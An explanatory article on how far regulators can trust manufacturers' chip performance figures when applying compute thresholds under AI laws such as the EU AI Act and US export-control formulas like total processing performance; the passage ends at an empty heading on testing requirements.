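# How reliable are chip makers' performance figures for AI rules based on computing power?

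## Where AI rules use hardware performance figures

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a legal rule applies. Some laws on artificial intelligence apply to a model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and United States export rules restrict the sale of chips that can perform more than a set number of operations per second. Under both kinds of rule, the calculation can depend partly on the chip speed that the manufacturer publishes. How far a regulator can rely on that figure depends on how the company arrived at it and whether anyone else can check it.

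### An amount of work and a speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. People often confuse the two, partly because writers have used "FLOPS" for both. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. It would take about 317 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the best-known legal threshold, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

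Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers (parameters) by running large amounts of data through it. Lawmakers wanted a measure that tracks what a model can do and that developers know early. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) sets out the case for using training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its abilities. Because large runs are expensive, developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before training starts, well before outsiders could test the model. A run of 10²⁶ operations also costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10²⁵, so universities and small firms stay below a high threshold.

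Heim also compares compute with scores on standard tests. A developer can lower its model's score on one test without changing the model much, whereas cutting compute usually makes the model less capable. This advantage of compute weakens as training methods improve, because the same ability then takes fewer operations. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, called the reliance on FLOP flawed and doubted that FLOP counts indicate much about a model's importance or risk. Heim replies to this kind of criticism that a threshold should only trigger a closer look. This is a fair defence of a threshold that developers can contest, but a weaker one where crossing the threshold is final.

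### The thresholds and their status

The European Union has two training-compute thresholds with different legal weight. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the Act, a "general-purpose" model is one that shows "significant generality", which developers cannot measure. The Commission therefore chose an indicative test: training compute above 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. It chose 10²³ FLOP because training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much compute. The test is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not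 general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 51(2) of the Act sets the higher line at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but bears the burden of proof. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will, and give its compute estimate to two significant figures with a description of the method.

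These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending regulation that entered into force a few days earlier postponed many of the Act's other deadlines but left these dates unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than thirty companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an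 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first US threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model to pass 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the threshold had lapsed.

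California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use training compute to define the models they cover. In California, retraining counts towards the total, as Huxiu notes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into an initial run and later rounds. The EU also counts cumulatively, including the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data.

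### The dispute over 10²⁵

The EU's higher threshold dates from 2023. Training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold relative to a fixed threshold about every seventeen months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, fifty times the EU threshold.

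By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not rule out. Many developers publish neither the size of their model nor the hardware they used, so Epoch AI often infers training compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a true figure of 7.9 × 10²⁴, wrongly placing the model above the threshold. An outsider cannot settle a close case like that without the developer's records.

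France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also backed a revision, along with a procedure for rebutting the presumption. The Commission can change the number itself, through a delegated act. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models looked likely to exceed the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

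Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would not limit the number of covered models for long. In 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For the existing threshold, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A higher threshold could also miss capable models, because developers now need less compute to reach a given capability. According to a comment published by Pinsent Masons, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached leading capabilities with fewer operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU, proposed regular reviews instead of a single correction.

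The Act's wording supports the view that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is out of date. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed "the most advanced models", which the European Commission reads as a moving standard. By that standard, a model at 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer near the frontier, whatever risks it poses. However, faster chips are a bad reason to change the threshold, even though Article 51(3) mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as one. Heim points out that a more efficient chip lowers the cost of each operation but doesn't change the relation between the number of operations and a model's ability.

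### The EU formula

The Commission offers providers two main ways to estimate training compute. An architecture-based estimate starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and needs no information about the chips. A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip in FLOP/s, averaged over chip types if the developer used several. U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved.

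The provider is legally responsible for all four terms. In practice, three come from its own records, since only the provider knows how many chips it ran, for how long and at what utilisation. The fourth, H, is a property of the chip's design and usually comes from the chip maker. The European Commission does not name the manufacturer's datasheet, or any other document, as the source for H. In its own examples, it assumes a peak performance figure for the Nvidia chip in question and sets utilisation at 50%.

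The formula multiplies four terms, so a peak that is 10% too high makes the total 10% too high if the other three stay the same. The Commission asks for an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. It also wants every operation counted equally whatever its precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. Chips run faster at lower precision, so a single chip can have several peaks, and someone has to choose which to enter as H.

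### Four kinds of number

Much of the confusion over computing figures comes from treating one of the following as if it were another.

- Peak performance is the speed a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. The manufacturer works it out from the design and prints it on the datasheet, in FLOP/s.
- A benchmark score is a measured result on a fixed task under stated rules, such as the minutes a machine takes to train a particular model. The manufacturer often runs the test itself. A score reflects software and memory as well as arithmetic, and converting it into FLOP/s takes further assumptions.
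- Utilisation is a ratio with no unit. The most useful version for training is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU: the operations per second that the model's arithmetic required, divided by the hardware's peak. Only somebody with access to the training run can measure it.
- Total operations is the quantity in the AI laws, in FLOP. Nobody reads it off a meter. The developer calculates it, from the hardware or from the model's design.

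Export rules use a chip's peak speed. The US measure, total processing performance, combines it with the bit length of the chip's operations. The EU's hardware-based estimate of total computation multiplies peak speed by utilisation. Neither calculation uses benchmark scores, but chip makers have the longest record of manipulating those, and outsiders have the most practice at detecting it.

### Who gains from which figure

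The companies that supply these figures benefit from higher or lower numbers depending on who will read them.

| Who supplies the figure | Figure | Occasion | Gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Peak performance, benchmark score | Selling to customers | A high figure |
| Chip maker | Peak performance | Seeking to sell a chip under export control | A low figure |
| Developer | Total operations | Close to a compute threshold | A low figure |
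| Developer | Utilisation | Showing off its engineering | A high figure |
| Developer | Utilisation | Estimating compute close to a threshold | A low figure |

A chip maker that sells worldwide faces both pressures on the same figure. It can respond honestly by designing a slower chip for the restricted market, or look for a way of counting performance that gives each audience the figure it prefers.

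Under AI laws, the interests of chip makers and AI developers partly offset each other. A generous peak performance figure raises the developer's estimated computing total, so a developer near the legal threshold has good reason to notice it. Developers may, however, be tempted to underestimate utilisation or to count too few chip-hours towards the model. The Commission lets providers leave out failed experiments, exploratory research, safety testing and the training of a larger model from which they distilled a smaller one. Each exclusion is defensible, but each depends on a judgement that an outsider would find hard to challenge.

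In November 2026, several campaign groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, warned EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Developers are most tempted to understate their compute when the true total is just over the threshold. A developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could escape a whole set of obligations by assuming slightly lower utilisation, whereas no believable adjustment would bring a total fifty times the threshold under it.

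## Peak performance on a chip's datasheet

Chip makers calculate peak performance from a chip's design, without needing to run it. In an endnote to the architecture paper for its 2026 AI chip, the US company AMD describes the peak figures as calculations by its own performance laboratory. The calculation uses three numbers, and anyone who has them can repeat it. The result is the H in the EU formula.

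### Building the figure

A chip contains many identical arithmetic units that work in step with a clock. In each clock cycle, every unit can do a fixed number of operations. So:

peak performance = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

The middle term depends on how makers count operations. Most of the arithmetic in AI models is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For each entry in the result, the chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. One multiplication and the addition that follows it are called a multiply-accumulate. Makers count this as two FLOP, though AI chips have circuits that do both in a single step.

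AMD's MI355X, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for AI that came out in 2025, makes a good worked example because AMD publishes all three terms in its architecture paper. The chip has 256 blocks of arithmetic circuits, which AMD calls compute units. At FP16, the 16-bit precision, each can do 4,096 operations per cycle, or 2,048 multiply-accumulates. The maximum clock rate is 2.4 gigahertz (GHz), or 2.4 billion cycles a second. That gives:

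256 × 4,096 × 2.4 × 10⁹ = 2.5166 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is about 2.5 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP), matching the 2.5166 in AMD's product brochure. The calculation can also reveal mistakes. For 4-bit numbers, AMD's architecture paper gives 16,834 operations per cycle, which would make 10.34 petaFLOP/s. The brochure gives 10.07, which requires 16,384, so the paper has two digits swapped.

Only a chip's active units count towards its peak performance, and there can be fewer of these than the full design contains. AMD puts 288 compute units on the MI355X but leaves up to 32 switched off so that it can still sell chips with small manufacturing faults. Only the 256 active units count. NVIDIA does the same with its H100. The full design has 144 blocks, but the faster version (SXM) has 132 and the slower one (PCIe) has 114, according to NVIDIA (2022). The faster version's peak is about 31% higher,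 so a developer whose records say only "H100" could use up the EU's whole 30% margin by picking the wrong version.

Performance figures can also differ by a factor of two depending on what counts as an operation. Chips and Cheese, a website that analyses processors, reports in *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) that each matrix unit of AMD's newest chip can do 8,192 4-bit operations per cycle. Each block has four matrix units, which makes 32,768, but the same article gives 65,536 per block. Both numbers can be right only if the 8,192 are multiply-accumulates, each counted as two operations in the larger figure. Multiplying 65,536 by 256 blocks and 2.4 GHz gives the 40.26 petaFLOP/s that AMD advertises, to within rounding.

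### Choices that change the headline

AMD's tables for the MI355X list peak performance from 0.08 petaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision to 20 petaFLOP/s at 4-bit precision with sparsity. All of these figures are correct, though the highest is 256 times the lowest.

Precision accounts for most of the range. Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can process more of them per cycle. On the MI355X, peak performance doubles from 16 bits to 8, and again from 8 to 4. Lower precision reduces accuracy, since a 4-bit number can take at most sixteen values, but developers can work around this by using shared scale factors for blocks of numbers.

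The next choice is whether to count multiplications by zero. Some chips can skip them if the zeros follow a regular pattern, usually two in every four consecutive numbers. A chip that skips half the work finishes in half the time, and its maker may then count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. The resulting figure is called sparse peak, while dense peak excludes the skipped operations. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* explains that a chip rated at 50 trillion dense operations per second would be rated at 100 trillion under sparse counting. It adds that forcing zeros into a model tends to make the model less accurate and takes extra effort during training. Qualcomm quotes dense figures for its own chips, so it has an interest in making sparse counting look bad, but its account of the doubling matches how NVIDIA counts.

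The H100's datasheet makes this easy to miss. It lists the FP16 peak as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP), with a footnote that adds "With sparsity" (NVIDIA, 2023). It omits the dense FP16 figure, which is half that, about 989 teraFLOP/s. A reader who looks for 989 will find it in the row for TF32, NVIDIA's shortened version of the 32-bit format, where it is a sparse figure. When NVIDIA announced the chip in 2022, it printed the dense and sparse peaks side by side.

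On its H100 product page, NVIDIA also promises "one petaflop" of 32-bit matrix multiplication "with zero code changes". That is the sparse TF32 figure, so a scientist whose matrices don't contain zeros the chip can skip should expect about half that speed.

Chip makers now lead with 4-bit numbers. On the specifications page for its 2026 system, NVIDIA credits a single Rubin GPU with 50 petaFLOP/s in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, for running finished models. A footnote marks this as sparse. The dense 4-bit figure, for training, is 35 petaFLOP/s, and at FP16 the chip reaches 4. In petaFLOP/s, four recent chips compare like this:

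| Chip | FP16, dense | FP8, dense | 4-bit, dense | Largest figure in the specifications | Largest divided by FP16 dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 3.96 (FP8, sparse) | 4 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 | 20 (4-bit, sparse) | 8 |
| AMD MI455X | 5.0 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 (4-bit, dense) | 8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 50 (4-bit, sparse) | 12.5 |

Two rules of thumb that worked for the H100 fail for Rubin. The first is to halve the sparse figure to get the dense peak, which gives 25 petaFLOP/s when the true figure is 35. NVIDIA says that a feature it calls adaptive compression boosts 4-bit performance on finished models, so the gain from sparsity is no longer a simple doubling. The second rule is to halve the speed each time the number of bits doubles. That would put Rubin's FP16 peak at 8.75 petaFLOP/s, more than twice the real one, because both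 2026 chips slow down by a factor of four or more between FP8 and FP16. An outsider who knows only the headline figure can therefore no longer work out the figure for a different precision.

Precision also affects a model's total under EU rules, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. At the same utilisation, an hour of training on a Rubin GPU adds almost nine times as many FLOP at 4 bits as at FP16. A developer that moves to lower precision therefore gets closer to the threshold without buying more chips. NVIDIA already lists a 4-bit peak for training, and AMD says its newest chip makes 4-bit training practical.

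### Clock rates and racks

AMD's MI355X and MI350X have the same 256 compute units. The liquid-cooled MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts and has a maximum clock rate of 2.4 GHz, while the air-cooled MI350X draws up to 1,000 watts and has a maximum of 2.2 GHz. The lower clock rate alone reduces the FP16 peak from 2.5 to 2.3 petaFLOP/s. AMD calculates both peaks from the maximum clock rate, though a chip that runs hot may slow down during weeks of heavy work.

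Clock rates can also change between a chip's announcement and its sale. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for the H100 in 2022 included 60 teraFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 1,000 for dense FP16 matrices. By 2023 these figures were 67 and 989. The number of units in the design had not changed, so the difference must come from the clock and from rounding. An estimate based on the preliminary figures would be about 10% too low for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 1% too high for dense FP16 matrices.

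Publishers differ in how they calculate peak performance. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, calculates theoretical peak from the processor's advertised clock rate and warns readers to allow for the faster "turbo" rate when judging a machine's efficiency. If a processor runs above its advertised rate, its true peak is higher than the listed one, so it looks more efficient than it is.

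In *Flipping the FLOPS*, Jem Davies of the British chip designer Arm set out a stricter approach (Davies, 2013). Arm counted only additions and multiplications that a programmer can call for directly, at a clock rate taken from a finished physical layout under stated conditions. It left out circuits that serve only graphics. Davies accepted that other companies might count differently but wrote that anyone who doesn't explain the numbers "must be trying to hide something". He also suggested that the industry might need a standard. Arm's headline figure at the time was for 32-bit numbers. At 32 bits, AMD's MI455X reaches 0.3 petaFLOP/s, less than 1% of the 40 petaFLOP/s that AMD gives in its conclusions.

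The last choice is how much hardware to include. NVIDIA's Rubin page lists one GPU at 50 petaFLOP/s, a rack of 72 at 3,600, and a 100-megawatt "AI factory" of 40,000 at 2 zettaFLOP/s (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ FLOP). The rack and factory figures are the sparse 4-bit figure for one GPU multiplied by the number of GPUs. Similarly, AMD's 2.9 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP) for its newest rack is 72 times 40.26 petaFLOP/s. These totals mislead only if the reader doesn't know which figure was multiplied. For example, the Rubin rack, at 3.6 exaFLOP/s, seems to beat El Capitan, a US government supercomputer with a theoretical peak of 2.8. But El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit numbers, and at 64 bits the rack reaches 0.0024 exaFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of El Capitan's peak.

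### Testing a claimed peak

A false peak figure would be hard to defend, because anyone with the chip can test it. The tester writes a short program that keeps the arithmetic units busy with numbers already on the chip, then divides the number of operations by the time taken. Davies reported that Arm's own test code reached 97% of the calculated rate on real hardware. Arm was checking its own figure, but it also promised to show the code.

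Apple launched the iPhone 17 in September 2025, advertising up to four times the AI computing power of earlier graphics hardware. It credited new matrix circuits but disclosed nothing about how they worked. Zakharko (2025) tested the phone independently in *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, using a program that repeated each multiplication of small matrices 64 times in a very large number of parallel groups. Because the program reused the same matrices, the phone hardly had to fetch anything from memory. Zakharko compared the answers with a reference calculation, threw out matrix sizes that gave wrong results, and kept the highest speed.

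The phone reached about 7.4 teraFLOP/s at FP16. It has five GPU cores, and its clock ran at about 1.46 GHz in a separate test, so each core performed about 1,000 operations per cycle. Chip designers favor powers of two, and the nearest is 1,024. Zakharko concluded that each core was designed for 1,024 operations per cycle, and that the gain over the previous generation at the same clock rate was indeed about fourfold. At 8 bits the gain was about 7.5-fold, which suggested to Zakharko that Apple had undersold the chip.

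This is good evidence for one claim about one phone. Apple had promised a ratio rather than a speed in FLOP/s, so Zakharko had to calculate the peak, using an estimated clock rate, as well as test it. Zakharko ran the tests outdoors on a cold autumn evening to keep the phone cool, but admitted that this may have made no difference. Still, one person could check Apple's claim with a phone and a weekend's worth of code. The same method works on a data-centre GPU.

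Such a test is better at catching a peak that is too low than one that is too high. One run faster than the stated peak is enough to refute it, but when a run is slower, the program is often the cause. Zakharko's speeds, for example, varied widely with the size of the matrices. A buyer who suspects an inflated figure should ask the maker for a program that reaches it. The test is more powerful under export rules, where a maker may want a low figure.

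### Peak and sustained speed

A chip's stated peak can be accurate even if no useful program comes near it. The supercomputer ranking is the best public record of this gap because it lists both a theoretical peak and a measured speed for each machine. The measured speed comes from Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers.

On the latest TOP500 list, published on 16 November (TOP500 2026), the fastest machine is LineShine, in Shenzhen. Its theoretical peak is 2,736 petaFLOP/s and its Linpack score is 2,198, or 80% of peak. El Capitan has a higher peak, 2,821 petaFLOP/s, but its Linpack score is only 1,809, or 64% of peak, so ranking by peak would reverse the top two.

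A second benchmark, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), is much harder on the machines. Its results appear in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). In petaFLOP/s:

| System | Theoretical peak | Linpack | Share of peak | HPCG | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% | 14.1 | 0.7% |
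| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.0 | 3.0% |

HPCG uses irregular matrices that are mostly zeros, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. According to Zakharko's figures for Apple's chips, one GPU core would need about 93 gigabytes a second to stay busy if every input came from main memory. Apple's M5 laptop chip has ten such cores sharing about 150 gigabytes a second, roughly a sixth of what they would need. Linpack avoids most of this problem by reusing numbers that are already on the chip, as do well-written matrix programs for AI. HPCG can't reuse nearly as much. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine, has less than a fifth of El Capitan's peak but almost matches it on HPCG.

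A measured score can exceed the listed peak. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s in a test that does most of its work at lower precision, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is almost six times its theoretical peak, which TOP500 calculates for 64-bit numbers. LineShine, which has no special circuits for low precision, reached 7.9 exaFLOP/s on the same test, less than half El Capitan's score, although it ranks first on Linpack.

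AI training consists mostly of dense matrix multiplication, so its speed relative to peak should be much closer to Linpack's than to HPCG's. The 50% utilisation in the European Commission's examples is about what Aurora achieves on Linpack.

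## Performance formulas in export controls

Peak speed alone is not enough to decide whether a machine needs an export licence, because machines differ in precision and design. The United States has used formulas that convert a manufacturer's specifications into a single number, and exporters need a licence above a set value. It has used three since the early 1990s: composite theoretical performance, adjusted peak performance and total processing performance. Each starts from the machine's theoretical speed. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to require laboratory tests of the result for some chips.

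### Composite theoretical performance

In 1990 the Commerce Department rated supercomputers by processor data rate, a measure of 64-bit arithmetic speed that came close to the peak speed makers advertised. That November, President George H. W. Bush asked the department to open international negotiations on supercomputer exports, and its officials proposed a new measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP). CTP combined a machine's speeds for logical, whole-number and floating-point operations, and took account of the length of the numbers and the speed of input and output. It was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

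In his 1991 column *If You Like Pointless Exercises*, the computer designer Gordon Bell objected that no machine could ever deliver its CTP, because the number "has no physical significance". Under the proposed formula, a machine that was fast at logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Bell accepted the old data rate only if the machine could deliver it on a test program. He suggested setting the limits with programs the industry already ran, such as Linpack, and choosing among them according to what the government wanted to control, such as weapons calculations or code-breaking.

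Bell had a commercial interest in the new measure. He was chief scientist at Stardent Computer, which made graphics workstations, and he complained that the measure would bring powerful workstations under control. Under his remedy, an exporter who wanted a low rating could also deliberately run the test slowly, which isn't possible with a theoretical formula because it doesn't depend on a test run.

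The department adopted CTP all the same. In the version that became law, a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one.

### Two audits of the MTOPS limit

In August 2000 President Clinton raised the limit for exports to countries such as Russia and China to 28,000 MTOPS. Four months later, *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the government's audit office, GAO, concluded that the system was ineffective. The limit applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on open sale. The report shows two such clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at a research centre in India. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that the necessary skills were available worldwide, although a cluster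 was harder to run than to build.

Government and industry experts also agreed that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure, partly because it gave poor estimates for new processor designs. The Commerce Department's technical advisers had examined three replacements. None would have solved the clustering problem, which arises with any formula that rates machines individually.

In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the export limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, on the grounds that ten named companies would soon be selling servers of about that power, each with 32 Intel Itanium processors. When GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server. The others had no plans to introduce one that year, and some had no plans to make one at all.

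The prediction had come from the industry. A lobby group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for the higher limit in a letter. Commerce officials could have studied foreign supply themselves, but told the auditors that they hadn't because industry had made its case informally. The department disagreed with the findings and maintained that its review had been thorough. The auditors asked for the market analysis the department said it had done, but did not receive it. By then the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993.

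The State Department defended the increase by arguing that clusters had made it pointless to control single machines. But the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster could not match a stand-alone supercomputer. If the Defense Department was right, the limit still restricted access to useful computing power, and raising it on the basis of a sales forecast weakened that control.

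### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace CTP. The United States made the change in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), is simpler:

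APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … for every processor in the computer

The formula multiplies a processor's peak speed, R, by a weight, W. R is measured in teraFLOP/s and counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraFLOPs, and the limit for China, India, Russia and similar destinations became 0.75. A non-vector machine reached that limit at a 64-bit peak of 2.5 teraFLOP/s, and a vector machine at about 0.83.

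APP met part of Bell's objection, since each R is a speed that a test program can approach. It also relied on manufacturers' claims. If the maker stated in a manual or brochure that a processor could do several operations at once, the exporter had to count them all.

In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO's auditors again objected to the evidence for the limit. They found that officials had judged worldwide supply partly from the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, whose entries came from the machines' owners and makers. Commerce replied that the list's organisers checked results at random and that a company caught exaggerating would lose credibility and sales. The Defense Department said it had compared listed machines with its own test data and found them consistent, but it would not disclose how many it had compared or whether any were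 in the countries of concern. Commerce's argument is plausible because an owner who submits a Linpack score has at least run a program. Even so, the auditors could not retrace how officials got from the data to 0.75. The new limit removed the licence requirement for all but one of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002.

### Total processing performance

When the Commerce Department brought AI chips under control in October 2022, APP was of little use, because AI chips do most of their work at 16 bits or fewer. The formula for chips, now known as total processing performance (TPP), is in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the US control list:

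TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, across all its processing units. Bit length is the number of bits in the operation's widest input. The formula multiplies by two because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. An official can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet's dense FLOP/s or integer figure, in trillions, by the number of bits. A chip with a peak of 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

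The three formulas differ greatly in how they treat low precision:

| Formula | Applies to | Weight of a 16-bit operation, relative to a 64-bit one |
|---|---|---|
| Composite theoretical performance | Computers, until 2006 | One half |
| Adjusted peak performance | Computers, since 2006 | Zero |
| Total processing performance | AI chips, since 2022 | One quarter |

If a chip works at several precisions, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. The choice hardly mattered on older chips, whose speed doubled each time the bits halved, but it matters on NVIDIA's Rubin, which has a TPP of 64,000 at FP16 (4 petaFLOP/s) and 140,000 at FP8 (17.5 petaFLOP/s). A smaller chip with the same ratio of FP8 to FP16 speed could have a TPP of 9,600 at FP16 and 21,000 at FP8.

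Only the dense peak counts, so TPP doesn't depend on how each maker chooses to credit skipped zeros.

TPP, like APP, depends on what manufacturers advertise. The technical notes tell exporters to assume the highest multiply-accumulate rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A company that exaggerates its chip's dense peak therefore also raises its TPP, and may need a licence that it would not have needed with an accurate figure. This gives manufacturers a reason not to exaggerate, but it does nothing about figures that are too low.

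### Chips built to fit a limit

NVIDIA responded to the limits by slowing the links between its chips. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it had a processing figure of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip until 2022, had a figure of 4,992 and links of 600. For China, NVIDIA made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400. It then cut the links of the H100 from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800, which was as fast as the H100 at FP16. Slower links matter mainly when many chips work together, as in training large models, and Chinese developers could partly make up for them with better software.

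In October 2023 the department dropped the test for links, which brought both chips under the controls. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each fell below the TPP limit. This partly addressed the clustering problem that GAO had described in 2000.

The next chip for China, the H20, has a dense FP16 peak of 148 teraFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. That is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400 for its density. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H20 was the upper bound of what Chinese firms could legally buy and about one-sixth as powerful as the H200. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. But the H20 could read from memory faster than an H100, which made it good at running finished models. Although the H20 was under the limit, the US government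 required a licence for it in April 2025.

Every one of these chips had an accurate TPP. NVIDIA cut whatever the formula measured and kept what it left out.

### The H200 and the MI325X

By contrast, officials fitted the January 2026 limits to chips already on sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the limits as narrowly tailored to these two products. Chips below both limits still need a licence for China or Macau, but officials judge each application case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

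The H200 is about 25% below the limit of 21,000 if its dense peak is counted. 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives its FP16 peak as 989.5 teraFLOP/s, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. NVIDIA's sparse figure, 1,979 teraFLOP/s, would give 31,664, which is 51% above the limit.

The MI325X is much closer to the limit. AMD rounds its FP16 peak to 1.3 petaFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 1,300 × 16 = 20,800, about 1% below the limit. Multiplying the chip's 304 compute units by 2,048 operations per cycle each and a maximum clock rate of 2.1 GHz gives 1,307 teraFLOP/s and a TPP of 20,919, only 0.4% below. AMD's rounding therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent margin. At 2.11 GHz, the chip would be over the limit.

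### The testing requirement

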